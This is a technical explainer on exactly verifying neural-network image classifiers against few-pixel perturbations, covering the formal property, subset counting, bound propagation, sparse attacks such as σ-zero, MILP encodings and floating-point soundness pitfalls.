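# Exact and deterministic verification of neural networks against few-pixel perturbations

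## What a few-pixel guarantee says and why it is hard to prove

Few-pixel robustness verification is the task of proving that a neural network keeps its classification of an image no matter how an attacker alters a small number of pixels. The attacker may choose any t pixels and set them to any values that a pixel can hold. Changing a single pixel is sometimes enough to change the classification. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, report on a network that correctly classified 70 of 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Some one-pixel change alters the classification of nine of those 70 images, while the other 61 are robust to every one-pixel change.

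Attack programs search for such changes, but a failed search does not prove that none exist, because a better search might have found one. A verifier is a program for proving that no permitted change alters the classification. The guarantee applies to one network, one image and one value of t. It establishes that the classification stays the same, not that it is correct. It also holds for smaller t, since an attacker who can change three pixels can do anything that an attacker who can change two can do, but it does not extend to larger t or to other images, however similar they look.

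### The property in symbols

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Much of this research uses the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, where each image is grey-scale, has 28 by 28 pixels, and is represented as a list of $v = 784$ numbers between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and an attacker who picks a pixel controls all three.

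A neural network computes $f$ in layers. Each unit of a layer, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and in most layers applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLUs make a single set of pixels hard to verify. Without them, the network would be one linear function, and a short calculation would settle its robustness.

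Write $\bar{x}$ for the given image and $D$ for the set of all possible images, in which every pixel value lies in its allowed range. The few-pixel ball of radius t, also known as the L0 ball, contains all images that differ from $\bar{x}$ in at most t pixels:

$$B_t(\bar{x}) = \{\, x \in D : |\{ i : x_i \neq \bar{x}_i \}| \le t \,\}.$$

The network is locally robust at $\bar{x}$ if it assigns the same class to every image in this ball. For the purposes of proof it is more convenient to speak of margins. Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts for $\bar{x}$. The margin over a rival class $j$ is the difference of the two scores, $m_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$, and the prediction holds while every margin is positive. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, accordingly state the goal as

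$$\min_{j \neq c} \; \min_{x \in B_t(\bar{x})} m_j(x) > 0.$$

This turns a question about classes into one about the sign of a function's minimum. A verifier can therefore show that the guarantee holds by finding a positive, provable lower bound on that minimum, without computing the minimum itself.

### What counts as a proof

A sound verifier never reports that a network is robust on an image where it is not. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, always reaches the right verdict. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown".

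The annual contest for neural network verifiers has examples of the weaker kinds. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe SuperSimple, which is incomplete by design. It searches for a counterexample, then calculates guaranteed bounds on the network's output, and answers "unknown" if neither step decides the case. Another entry, SobolBox, evaluates the network at many sample points, refines the most extreme ones, and declares a property proven if the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. The true range may be wider and include a violation, so these verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound", according to the tool's own description. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

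Other certificates hold with high probability. One well-known method for few-pixel attacks classifies many copies of the image, each with a random selection of pixels blanked out, and takes a majority vote. A statistical argument then limits how far t altered pixels can shift the vote. Unlike a deterministic proof about the original network, this certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong and applies to the voting procedure, which is a different and slower classifier.

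Soundness theorems usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step and may add numbers in a different order from one machine to the next. A proof about the mathematical function therefore needs a further argument before it applies to the running program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploited this difference using networks that contained a deliberate backdoor. In its experiments, leading verifiers that are sound in theory failed to bound the outputs of the deployed programs correctly. The organisers of the contest ran into the same problem when checking counterexamples close to a decision boundary, and settled on one fixed software version as the reference.

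### Counting the subsets

Suppose the attacker must announce the t pixels in advance. The possible images then form a box neighbourhood, in which the announced pixels can take any allowed values and all others stay fixed. This box is a flat piece of dimension t (3t for colour images) that contains $\bar{x}$. The few-pixel ball is the union of these boxes, one for each of the $\binom{v}{t}$ ways to choose t pixels out of v. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen draw the smallest interesting case, an image of three pixels with t = 2. The set of all images is then a cube, and the ball consists of three planes that cross at the given image.

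The network is robust on the ball exactly when it is robust on every piece. Each piece is a problem that existing verifiers can handle, so the most direct method is to check them one after another. For a 784-pixel image, at an assumed millisecond per piece, the bill looks like this:

| t | Subsets of t pixels | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 0.8 seconds |
| 2 | 306,936 | 5 minutes |
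| 3 | 80,007,984 | 22 hours |
| 4 | about 1.6·10^10 | 6 months |
| 5 | about 2.4·10^12 | 77 years |
| 6 | about 3.2·10^14 | 10,000 years |

These times are for a single image. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image takes longer, because it has 178 million subsets even at t = 3.

A millisecond per query is also optimistic. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, timed 750,000 pixel-set queries on a conventionally trained digit classifier. Using a fast incomplete verifier and one A100 graphics processor, they needed 4,925 seconds, or about 6.6 milliseconds per query. At that rate, t = 3 takes six days and t = 5 about five centuries. Adding processors shortens the wait only in proportion to their number. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call the one-by-one method infeasible for t greater than 2. For t = 3 that depends on how much computing time is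 reasonable, but from t = 5 onwards it is hard to dispute. A general shortcut is also unlikely, because computing the largest t for which an image is safe is NP-hard.

### Why ordinary verifiers do not apply directly

Most research on verifying image classifiers assumes an attacker who may change every pixel, but each only slightly. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) write in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* that many verifiers exist for this setting but very little work addresses few-pixel changes. The 2026 contest also leans towards this setting. Its vision transformer benchmark, for instance, lets each colour value change by at most 1/255 of its range.

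The images such an attacker can reach form a box, in which each pixel can take any value in its own interval regardless of the others. The pixels in the few-pixel ball are not independent, because once t of them have changed, the rest must stay fixed. The ball is also not convex. For example, when t = 1, the ball contains an image in which only the first pixel has changed and another in which only the second has. Their average differs from the original in both pixels, so it lies outside the ball.

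The smallest box that contains the ball is $D$, the set of all images, even for t = 1. Changing one pixel is always permitted, so for any pixel and any allowed value, the ball contains an image in which that pixel has that value. The interval for every pixel is therefore its full range. If an ordinary verifier proved the network robust on this box, the network would also be robust on the ball, but it would have to give the same answer for every digit. No useful classifier does this, so the verifier cannot prove robustness for any image, whether or not the classifier is robust on the ball around it.

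Fixing the pixels beforehand removes the obstacle. One of the contest's tasks, on the large VGGNet-16 network, includes changes to a single pixel, but a random seed selects the pixel before verification begins. This leaves one box neighbourhood, which an ordinary verifier can work on. Ladner and colleagues list the task among the image benchmarks without special treatment. A few-pixel verifier can thus use an ordinary one as a component, as long as it selects which sets of pixels to submit and keeps their number down.

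### Bounds on one neuron

The component in question nearly always works by bound propagation. It encloses each neuron between linear functions of the input, layer by layer, until it arrives at a guaranteed lower limit on the margin. An example that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use shows the principle. Three inputs $y_1, y_2, y_3$ may range from −1 to 1, and the given image is (−0.3, 0, 0.65). A neuron in the first layer computes

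$$n = 2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3,$$

which comes to 3.95 for this image. To find the lowest value that $n$ can take when all three inputs are free, push each input to whichever end of its range lowers the sum: −1 for $y_1$, 1 for $y_2$ and −1 for $y_3$. The result is −12. The opposite choice gives the highest value, 12.

Next comes the ReLU. Had the lower limit $l$ been at least zero, the ReLU would pass every value through unchanged. Had the upper limit $u$ been at most zero, it would always return zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and replacing the ReLU by the matching linear function costs no accuracy. With limits of −12 and 12 the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to enclose a bent line between two straight ones. A common choice is

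$$\lambda n \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(n) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(n - l)}{u - l}, \qquad \lambda \in \{0, 1\}.$$

At $n = 0$ the true output is 0, but the upper line is at 6. This slack carries into later layers, which usually add more.

If the attacker can change only the first two inputs, $y_3$ stays at 0.65, the limits on $n$ shrink to −0.45 and 9.55, and the upper line at $n = 0$ drops to 0.43. Fewer free pixels mean narrower intervals, fewer unstable neurons and a better chance that the final limit on the margin is positive. But a proof for a set of 50 pixels covers all the t-pixel subsets inside it, so checking larger sets reduces the number of proofs needed. Few-pixel verification is largely a matter of balancing the difficulty of each proof against the number of proofs.

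If the lower limit is not positive, bound propagation alone does not show whether the network has a real weakness or the bounds are too loose. In the example, two such neurons feed an output that should never be negative. With all three inputs free, bound propagation gives a lower limit of −1 for that output, but a tighter calculation confirms that the output is positive for every change of two inputs. How often the bounds are inconclusive depends on the method and the network. On a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, Das and colleagues could prove 13.0 per cent of their pixel sets safe with plain intervals, and 54.3 per cent with a verifier that also tracks how neurons depend on common inputs.

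### The procedure in outline

Complete few-pixel verifiers handle both the large number of subsets and the looseness of the bounds by combining fast methods with slower, more exact ones. It helps to run an attack first, because finding an altered image with a different classification settles the question. If the attack finds nothing, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the margins for the whole ball or for large sets of pixels. A positive bound verifies all the t-pixel subsets it covers. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into smaller sets of pixels that together still cover every t-pixel subset, and calculates new bounds. Covering designs, a branch of combinatorics, provide ways to do this with few sets. If a set has only t pixels left and the bound still fails, the verifier passes it to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are systems of linear constraints where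 some variables must be whole numbers. The solver either finds an altered image with a different classification or proves that the set contains none. Calzone, published in 2023, and its successor CoVerD work this way, and FocusBranch, the verifier of Deng and colleagues, adds a second way of splitting. Deng and colleagues prove that FocusBranch is sound if the solver is sound, and that it will verify every robust image if the solver is also complete. The splitting always ends, because no set can shrink below t pixels, but in the worst case the solver must check all $\binom{v}{t}$ subsets.

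## Stating the property exactly and removing images an attack already breaks

The claim that a network withstands any change of three pixels can mean different things, depending on how one counts changes, which values a changed pixel may take, and how the image is processed before the first layer. A proof and an attack are relevant to each other only if all three are the same for both.

### Pixels or colour values

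For grey-scale images, counting pixels and counting numbers give the same result. For colour images they differ. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour channels has changed:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{v} \; \max_{j=1,2,3} \mathbf{1}[\,x_{ij} \neq \bar{x}_{ij}\,].$$

Deng and colleagues use the same pixel-wise count for FocusBranch. A value-wise count treats each changed color value as a separate change, so changing a single pixel can count as three changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values.

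Whether the limit counts pixels or single colour values can change the verdict. Suppose the margin is 0.9, and an attacker can lower it by up to 0.4 through the red value of one pixel, 0.3 through the green and 0.3 through the blue, with the three effects adding up. If no other pixel matters, the network is robust to every change of one value but not to every change of one pixel, because changing all three of this pixel's values can lower the margin to −0.1.

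A proof for t pixels also covers every change of t values, since t values belong to at most t pixels. A proof for values covers every change of t pixels only if it allows 3t values to change. The pixel-wise property is therefore stronger, although it involves fewer subsets. A CIFAR-10 image has 178 million sets of three pixels and 4.8 billion sets of three values. Each subset is harder to verify, however, because three free pixels mean nine free inputs, which loosens the bounds. For this reason, Deng and colleagues test their CIFAR-10 network only at t = 3, and even there FocusBranch relies heavily on the exact solver.

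### What a changed pixel may become

The usual assumption is that a changed pixel may take any value from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein point out that such changes are often easy to see, and they study two narrower ranges. One keeps each channel within a fixed distance of its original value. The other ties the permitted change to the local contrast:

$$x_{ij} = (1 + a_i\, g_{ij})\,\bar{x}_{ij}, \qquad -\kappa \le a_i \le \kappa.$$

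Here $g_{ij}$ measures how much channel $j$ varies between pixel $i$ and its immediate neighbours, in either the horizontal or the vertical direction, whichever varies less. The attack therefore cannot change a pixel whose colour matches its neighbours in either direction. The attacker also controls only one number per pixel, $a_i$, instead of three. In one of the paper's example images, the unrestricted attack visibly alters 0.04 per cent of the pixels, while the contrast-based attack alters 2.7 per cent but is hard to notice.

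A proof for the full range also covers every narrower range, but an attack that uses the full range may not disprove a claim about a narrower one, because the altered image may fall outside it. The same is true of stored images, which usually allow only 256 levels per value. All 256 lie between 0 and 1, so a proof over the whole interval includes them, but an attack that depends on a level in between may stop working once the image is saved and rounded.

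### Standardised inputs

Many networks do not receive pixel values directly. A preparatory step subtracts the average value of the training images and divides by their standard deviation. For MNIST the customary figures are 0.1307 and 0.3081, so the network receives

$$z = \frac{x - 0.1307}{0.3081}.$$

Black goes from 0 to −0.42, and white goes from 1 to 2.82. The step treats each value separately, so the number of changed pixels stays the same, but a changed pixel can now take values in about [−0.42, 2.82].

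A verifier that still assumes [0, 1] checks too small a space. Converted back to brightness, its interval runs from 0.13 (dark grey) to 0.44 (medium grey), which excludes black and white and is 31 per cent of the correct length. When five pixels vary together, the verifier covers about 0.3 per cent of the volume it should.

This can produce a false proof even when the rest of the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the margin is 6 and falls by 1 for every unit added to the standardised value of any of three black pixels. Turning all three white adds about 3.25 to each, which lowers the margin to −3.74 and changes the classification. If the verifier assumes that standardised values have a maximum of 1, it lets each pixel rise by only 1.42. It then calculates a minimum margin of about 1.73 and wrongly reports the image as safe.

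Deng and colleagues ran into this error with *auto_LiRPA*, Verified Intelligence's software library for bound propagation and the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification contest. The library has an option for L0 perturbations, which its *Examples* page presents as a way to train networks against few-pixel changes. In their experiments, the library reported some images as verified although other tools, including σ-zero and several verifiers, had already found successful attacks within the same t. They traced the fault to the L0 routine, which assumes that every input lies in [0, 1] whatever bounds the user supplies. Their networks can take standardised inputs, which may fall outside that range. They left the library out of their comparison.

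The underlying method is sound. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which introduced it, proves that the linear bounds hold for every input in a specified set. The last step minimises the lower bound over that same set, which does not have to be [0, 1]. The code assumed [0, 1], which is correct for a network that takes raw pixel values but was the wrong set here. Results for ordinary boxes do not depend on the L0 routine.

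To avoid the mistake, one can either convert the permitted range along with the image, separately for each colour channel if their averages differ, or make standardisation the first layer of the network and keep the range at [0, 1]. The extra layer is linear, so it does not loosen the bounds, and it lets the attack and the verifier work on the same raw image.

### Why the attack comes first

If some change to t pixels alters the classification, no proof of robustness exists, and a verifier can spend a long time splitting sets before it reaches the vulnerable pixels and finds the attack. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that FocusBranch is slow to find such attacks. It processes all sets at one depth before moving to the next so that it can send them to the GPUs in large batches, and this delays its processing of the small sets that would reveal an attack.

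An attack program needs far less time than a verifier, and one evaluation of the network on the altered image is enough to confirm a success. For the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test sets (the latter contains small grey-scale pictures of clothing), Deng and colleagues used the attack *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. It searches for the smallest number of changed values that makes the network misclassify an image. On two MNIST networks it took about 0.3 seconds per image, whereas Deng and colleagues allow their verifier 30 minutes for most networks.

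### How σ-zero searches

The attack follows gradients, which show how a small change to each input would affect a quantity that one wants to reduce. The number of changed values has no useful gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value moves. Cinà and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. For a change $\delta$ to an image with $d$ values, they minimise

$$L(\bar{x} + \delta) + \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

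A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, nearly a full count, while a change of 0.03 adds 0.47. The term $L$ is the smallest margin plus 1 while the network gives the right class and zero otherwise. The search therefore works mostly toward a misclassification until it finds one, and then only has to reduce the count.

The search starts from the unaltered image with a step size of 1 and a threshold of 0.3. In the main experiments it then repeats this round 1,000 times:

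1. Compute the gradient and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Move $\delta$ one step in the direction that lowers the objective, and clip the altered image to [0, 1].
3. Restore every value whose change is smaller than the threshold.
4. Reduce the step size according to a fixed schedule.
5. Raise the threshold by 0.01 times the step size if the network now misclassifies the image, and lower it by the same amount if it does not.
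6. Keep the result if it is a successful attack with fewer changed values than any before it.

The attack is sparse mainly because of the restoring step. Without it, the median attack on one CIFAR-10 network changed at least 3,000 of the 3,072 values, most of them slightly, compared with 32 for the complete method.

On the two MNIST networks, σ-zero broke every test image, with a median of 16 changed values on one and 9 on the other. These figures are upper limits on the size of the smallest attack. On the first network, an older program, SparseFool, needed a median of 469 values and another, FMN, needed 29. σ-zero is not always the strongest attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, a competitor broke 55.9 per cent of the images within 24 changed values, while σ-zero broke 55.7 per cent.

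### Why the counts do not match on colour images

Cinà and colleagues let every attack in their comparison change colour values independently, so an attack that changes 32 values may touch as many as 32 pixels or as few as 11. If σ-zero succeeds by changing at most t values, it has also changed at most t pixels, and the image can be set aside. But σ-zero can miss attacks that change few pixels, because changing all three channels of two pixels counts as six changes, the same as changing one channel in each of six pixels. The number of pixels changed in the finished attack is a valid upper limit on the number needed, though σ-zero does not minimise it.

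Deng and colleagues therefore reused attack results from earlier work on CoVerD for their CIFAR-10 network instead of running σ-zero. CornerSearch, an attack by Croce and Hein, does count pixels. It tries the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is 0 or 1, at each pixel and ranks these one-pixel changes by their effect on the class scores. If no single change succeeds, it combines two at random, then three and so on, favouring those ranked highest. On a CIFAR-10 network, the median successful attack needed only two pixels. Because CornerSearch tries only extreme colours, it can miss an attack that depends on an intermediate one.

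### Candidate images

An image is a candidate for verification at a given t if the network classifies it correctly and no successful attack within t pixels is known. Misclassified images are excluded because the network gets them wrong without an attack. For each correctly classified image, Deng and colleagues record the number of pixels in the smallest known attack and skip the image whenever t is at least that large, so one attack run serves every value of t.

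The number of candidates falls as t grows. On one MNIST network with 512 neurons, which classified all 100 test images correctly, 90 images were candidates at t = 3, 72 at t = 4, 57 at t = 5 and 46 at t = 6. The known attacks came from σ-zero, FocusBranch at smaller t, and earlier verifiers.

The word "known" matters in this definition because verifiers usually report their results as a share of the candidates. At t = 5 on this network, FocusBranch proved 52 of the 57 candidates (91 per cent) robust and ran out of time on the other five. If a better attack broke those five images, the share would rise to 100 per cent without any additional proofs. The results establish that between 52 and 57 of the 100 images withstand every change of five pixels.

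### Finding the exact radius

The exact radius of an image is the largest t for which the network is robust on its few-pixel ball. A proof of robustness gives a lower bound on the radius, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If an attack succeeds with six pixels and a verifier proves the image robust at t = 5, the radius is exactly 5. The proof also shows that no attack can succeed with fewer than six pixels, which σ-zero could not have established on its own. If the best known attack needed nine pixels instead, the radius could be anything from 5 to 8.

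For colour images the unit matters on both sides:

| Result | Consequence for the exact radius in pixels |
|---|---|
| Proof for every change of 5 pixels | at least 5 |
| Proof for every change of 5 values | at least 1 |
| Attack that changes 6 pixels | at most 5 |
| Attack that changes 6 values | at most 5, or at most 1 if the values belong to two pixels |

To close the gap, one can run the verifier with t set to one pixel fewer than the smallest known attack uses. If it proves robustness there, the radius is known exactly. If it finds an attack instead, the upper limit drops and one repeats the process from the new limit. If time runs out, a proof at a smaller t still raises the lower limit. Deng and colleagues show several images for which FocusBranch proved robustness at one t while an attack exists at t + 1. The exact solver found those attacks, and an ordinary evaluation of the network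 confirmed them.

The two limits also help check the software. If the same image has both a proof at t = 5 and a confirmed four-pixel attack, either the two programs are using different properties or the proof is wrong.

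## Encoding the problem as a mixed-integer program

A linear program is the problem of minimising a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear constraints. The few-pixel problem nearly has this form, because the limits on pixel values are linear and so is the network apart from its ReLUs. The exceptions are the bend in each ReLU and the attacker's choice of which pixels to change. Both reduce to yes-or-no choices, which variables restricted to 0 or 1 can express. Adding these binary variables turns the linear program into a MILP. In theory this involves no approximation, because the minimum of the MILP is exactly the lowest margin in the few-pixel ball.

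### One binary variable per ReLU

Few-pixel verifiers take their encoding of the network from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, which introduced the complete verifier MIPVerify. Let $n$ be the input of a ReLU and $y$ its output, and suppose that $n$ always lies between a lower limit $l < 0$ and an upper limit $u > 0$. A binary variable $a$ records whether the ReLU is on (1) or off (0). Four inequalities then replace the equation $y = \max(0, n)$:

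$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge n, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le n - l\,(1 - a).$$

When $a = 0$, the constraint $y \le u\,a$ becomes $y \le 0$. Together with $y \ge 0$ this gives $y = 0$, and $y \ge n$ then requires $n \le 0$. The remaining constraint becomes $y \le n - l$, which has no effect because $n$ is never below $l$. When $a = 1$, that constraint becomes $y \le n$. Together with $y \ge n$ this gives $y = n$, and $y \ge 0$ then requires $n \ge 0$. The constraint $y \le u\,a$ becomes $y \le u$, which has no effect.

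If $a$ could take any value between 0 and 1, the same inequalities would describe a triangle whose sides are the two arms of the ReLU and the straight upper line that bound propagation uses. Requiring $a$ to be a whole number removes the interior of the triangle.

Max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, can be encoded similarly, with one binary variable per value. Convolutions and other linear layers need only equations. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no exact encoding of this kind.

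### One switch per pixel

MIPVerify accepts any set of permitted images that is a union of polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces. The few-pixel ball is a union of boxes, so it qualifies, but listing a trillion boxes one by one is hopeless. Binary switches describe them all at once. Give each pixel $i$ a switch $s_i$, and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the lowest and highest values that the pixel can hold. Then require

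$$\bar{x}_i - s_i(\bar{x}_i - p_i) \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; \bar{x}_i + s_i(q_i - \bar{x}_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{v} s_i \le t, \qquad s_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

When $s_i = 0$, both ends of the interval equal $\bar{x}_i$, so the pixel keeps its original value. When $s_i = 1$, the interval is the full range from $p_i$ to $q_i$. The pixel can still keep its original value in this case, so the encoding also covers images with fewer than $t$ changed pixels. For a black pixel with range $[0, 1]$, the constraint is $0 \le x_i \le s_i$.

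In a colour image, the three channels of a pixel each have their own pair of inequalities but share one switch. Giving every channel its own switch would encode the weaker, value-wise property.

The complete program minimises the margin $m_j(x)$ subject to the pixel constraints, the equations of the linear layers and four inequalities for each ReLU. With ten classes, the verifier can either solve a separate program for each of the nine margins or cover all rivals in one program by encoding the largest rival score like a max-pooling layer. Either way, it can stop as soon as the solver finds an image with a margin of zero or less, or proves that every margin is positive.

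### A worked example

Take an image of three pixels, all black, with values in [0, 1], and suppose there is a single rival class with margin

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 - 1).$$

The two ReLUs have inputs $n_1$ and $n_2$. On the original image both ReLUs return zero, so the margin is 1.5. The MILP has five binary variables: three switches and one variable for each ReLU.

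At t = 1, turning the first or the second pixel white raises $n_1$ to 1 and lowers the margin to 0.5. Changing the third pixel has no effect. The minimum margin is 0.5, so the network is robust. At t = 2, turning the first two pixels white raises $n_1$ to 2 and lowers the margin to −0.5. Allowing the third pixel to change as well does not lower it further.

A solver reaches these answers by branch and bound. It drops the whole-number requirements and solves the resulting linear program, which gives a lower bound on the true minimum. If this is not enough to determine the answer, it picks a binary variable with a fractional value, fixes it at 0 in one branch and at 1 in the other, and solves both.

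Suppose the limits come from letting all three pixels vary freely, which gives −1 to 2 for $n_1$ and −1 to 1 for $n_2$. At t = 1 the search then runs as follows:

1. The first linear program returns −0.33, at the image (1, 0, 0). There the straight upper lines allow outputs of 1.33 and 0.5, whereas the real ReLUs return 1 and 0.
2. With the first ReLU fixed off, the lower bound rises to 1, which closes this branch.
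3. With the first ReLU fixed on, the bound is 0, which is not yet positive.
4. Fixing the second ReLU off as well gives 0.5.
5. Fixing it on also gives 0.5, and the proof is complete.

At t = 2, the first linear program leads to the image (1, 1, 0). Evaluating the network on this image gives −0.5, so the attack succeeds and the search can stop.

### How tighter limits remove binary variables

The limits −1 to 2 and −1 to 1 are correct but loose for t = 1. If only one pixel can change, $n_1$ cannot exceed 1 and $n_2$ cannot exceed 0. The second ReLU is therefore always off, so its binary variable and four inequalities can be removed. For the first ReLU, reducing the upper limit from 2 to 1 lowers the straight line. The first linear program now returns 0.5, the exact minimum, so the solver never has to branch and solves one linear program instead of five.

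The same effect decides whether MILP is practical for real networks. Tjeng and colleagues measured it for attackers who may change every pixel slightly, by at most 0.1 on MNIST:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs per image | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with certified bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same architecture, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
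| Larger convolutional, trained with certified bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Fully connected, trained on attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, trained with certified bounds of another type | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The network with 48,064 ReLUs was faster to verify than one with 500, because verification time depends far more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total. It also depends on how many rival classes the limits rule out in advance. The limits rule out a rival class if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

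MIPVerify first computes its limits with interval arithmetic, as for the three-input neuron in the first section. It solves a linear program for a tighter limit only if a ReLU still looks unstable. Skipping interval arithmetic roughly doubled the total time on the small convolutional network with certified training. Replacing $l$ and $u$ by −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, raised the average time per image from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds.

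In another of these tests, Tjeng and colleagues calculated the limits as if the input could be any valid image, and imposed the restriction on the attacker only afterwards. The average time rose to 58 seconds, and the number of linear programs in the search tree rose from about 2 to 650. Taking the limits from the smallest box around a few-pixel ball amounts to the same calculation, because that box contains every valid image. Interval arithmetic gives the best possible limits for the first layer when each input varies independently, but in the few-pixel ball the inputs share a budget of t changes. In the example, interval arithmetic puts the upper limit of $n_2$ at 1, when the correct value for t = 1 is 0. A program for the whole ball therefore needs limits that take the budget into account.

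### The program for one fixed set of pixels

The switches are unnecessary if the verifier has already chosen which t pixels may change. All other pixels become constants, the permitted images form a box, and the only binary variables left are those of the unstable ReLUs. There are usually fewer of these as well, because less of the input can move. For t = 2, the three-pixel example splits into three such programs:

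| Free pixels | Range of $n_1$ | Range of $n_2$ | Binary variables | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

At t = 2, the program for the whole ball has five binary variables, while the program for each pair of pixels has at most two. The program for the pair that can cause a misclassification needs none, because fixing the third pixel reduces the margin to the linear expression $1.5 - x_1 - x_2$.

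The drawback is that one MNIST image requires 2.4 trillion programs at t = 5. Calzone, CoVerD and FocusBranch therefore use the small program only for the sets of t pixels that bound propagation cannot prove safe. FocusBranch uses the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues and passes the program to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

### How well each program works in practice

Deng and colleagues also tried the single large program, with the pixel-wise limit and the network in one MILP, again using Gurobi. They combined the results for t = 3 to 6, counting each image once for every t:

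| Method | Networks | Verified | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single MILP | Fully connected | 1,245 | 58.7 s |
| FocusBranch | Fully connected | 1,599 | 44.6 s |
| Single MILP | Convolutional | 0 | – |
| FocusBranch | Convolutional | 1,200 | – |

Of the 1,817 candidates on the fully connected networks, the single MILP proved 69 per cent and FocusBranch proved 88 per cent. These are respectable results for a general-purpose solver. CoVerD with top-t bounds, a verifier built for this problem, proved 1,235 (68 per cent) on the same networks. The mean times understate FocusBranch's advantage, because each average covers only the images that the method verified, and FocusBranch verified more of the hard ones.

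The single MILP failed completely on convolutional networks, likely in part because of their size. The fully connected networks have 384 to 1,536 neurons, while the convolutional ones have at least 3,604, and each unstable neuron adds a binary variable to the 784 pixel switches. CoVerD with top-t bounds still proved 196 convolutional instances at t = 5 alone, so splitting the ball into pixel sets helps on these networks.

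FocusBranch called the solver for its small programs in only 206 (7.4 per cent) of the 2,799 instances it verified. The share was 9.5 per cent on fully connected networks and 4.5 per cent on convolutional ones. It peaked at 10.1 per cent for t = 4 pixels and fell to 2.7 per cent for t = 6. These figures exclude images on which FocusBranch timed out. Images with many sets that need the solver are more likely to time out, which may explain the low share at t = 6.

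The solver is still needed for those 206 instances, and it matters more on harder networks. At t = 3, it is needed as much for the largest MNIST network, with 34,688 neurons, as for the CIFAR-10 network. Deng and colleagues ran 50 solver processes in parallel for the CIFAR-10 network instead of the usual five.

Since each small program concerns an ordinary box, any complete verifier could replace Gurobi. Deng and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN and found it ten times slower on average. They tested it only at t = 3 on their smallest network, which has 384 neurons and takes FocusBranch less than 0.1 seconds per image. On problems this small, setup time per query may matter more than the quality of the search. α,β-CROWN was designed for larger networks, where the result could differ.

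### Rounding and the word "exact"

The encoding is exact for real numbers, but MILP solvers usually compute in floating-point arithmetic, with about 16 significant digits, and accept small constraint violations. With default settings, Gurobi allows constraints to be violated by up to $10^{-6}$ and treats a variable as an integer if it is within $10^{-5}$ of one. If a ReLU has the loose upper limit $u = 1000$ and the solver accepts $a = 10^{-5}$ as zero, the constraint $y \le u\,a$ allows an output of 0.01 from a ReLU that should be inactive. Tighter limits reduce this error proportionally, so they make the result more reliable as well as faster to compute.

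A leak of this kind gives the attacker too much freedom, so it typically produces a false attack. Evaluating the network on the proposed image reveals the error. False proofs are more dangerous because no such simple check exists. A false proof can arise if rounding makes the solver discard a branch that contains a real attack, or if a limit $l$ or $u$ is slightly too tight and excludes values the neuron can take.

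In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed how to find false robustness claims in networks that nobody had tampered with. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just declared it robust, so that dimming it by another ten-millionth would have changed the verdict. They then used the verifier to find the permitted image with the lowest margin, and added random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel until the running network misclassified it. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, using 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of running the network.

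The attack's success depended on how the computer carried out the convolutions. On CIFAR-10, with identical weights and the same type of processor, the attack succeeded for 25 of 32 images with a fast method that has larger rounding errors, and for 6 of 32 with another method.

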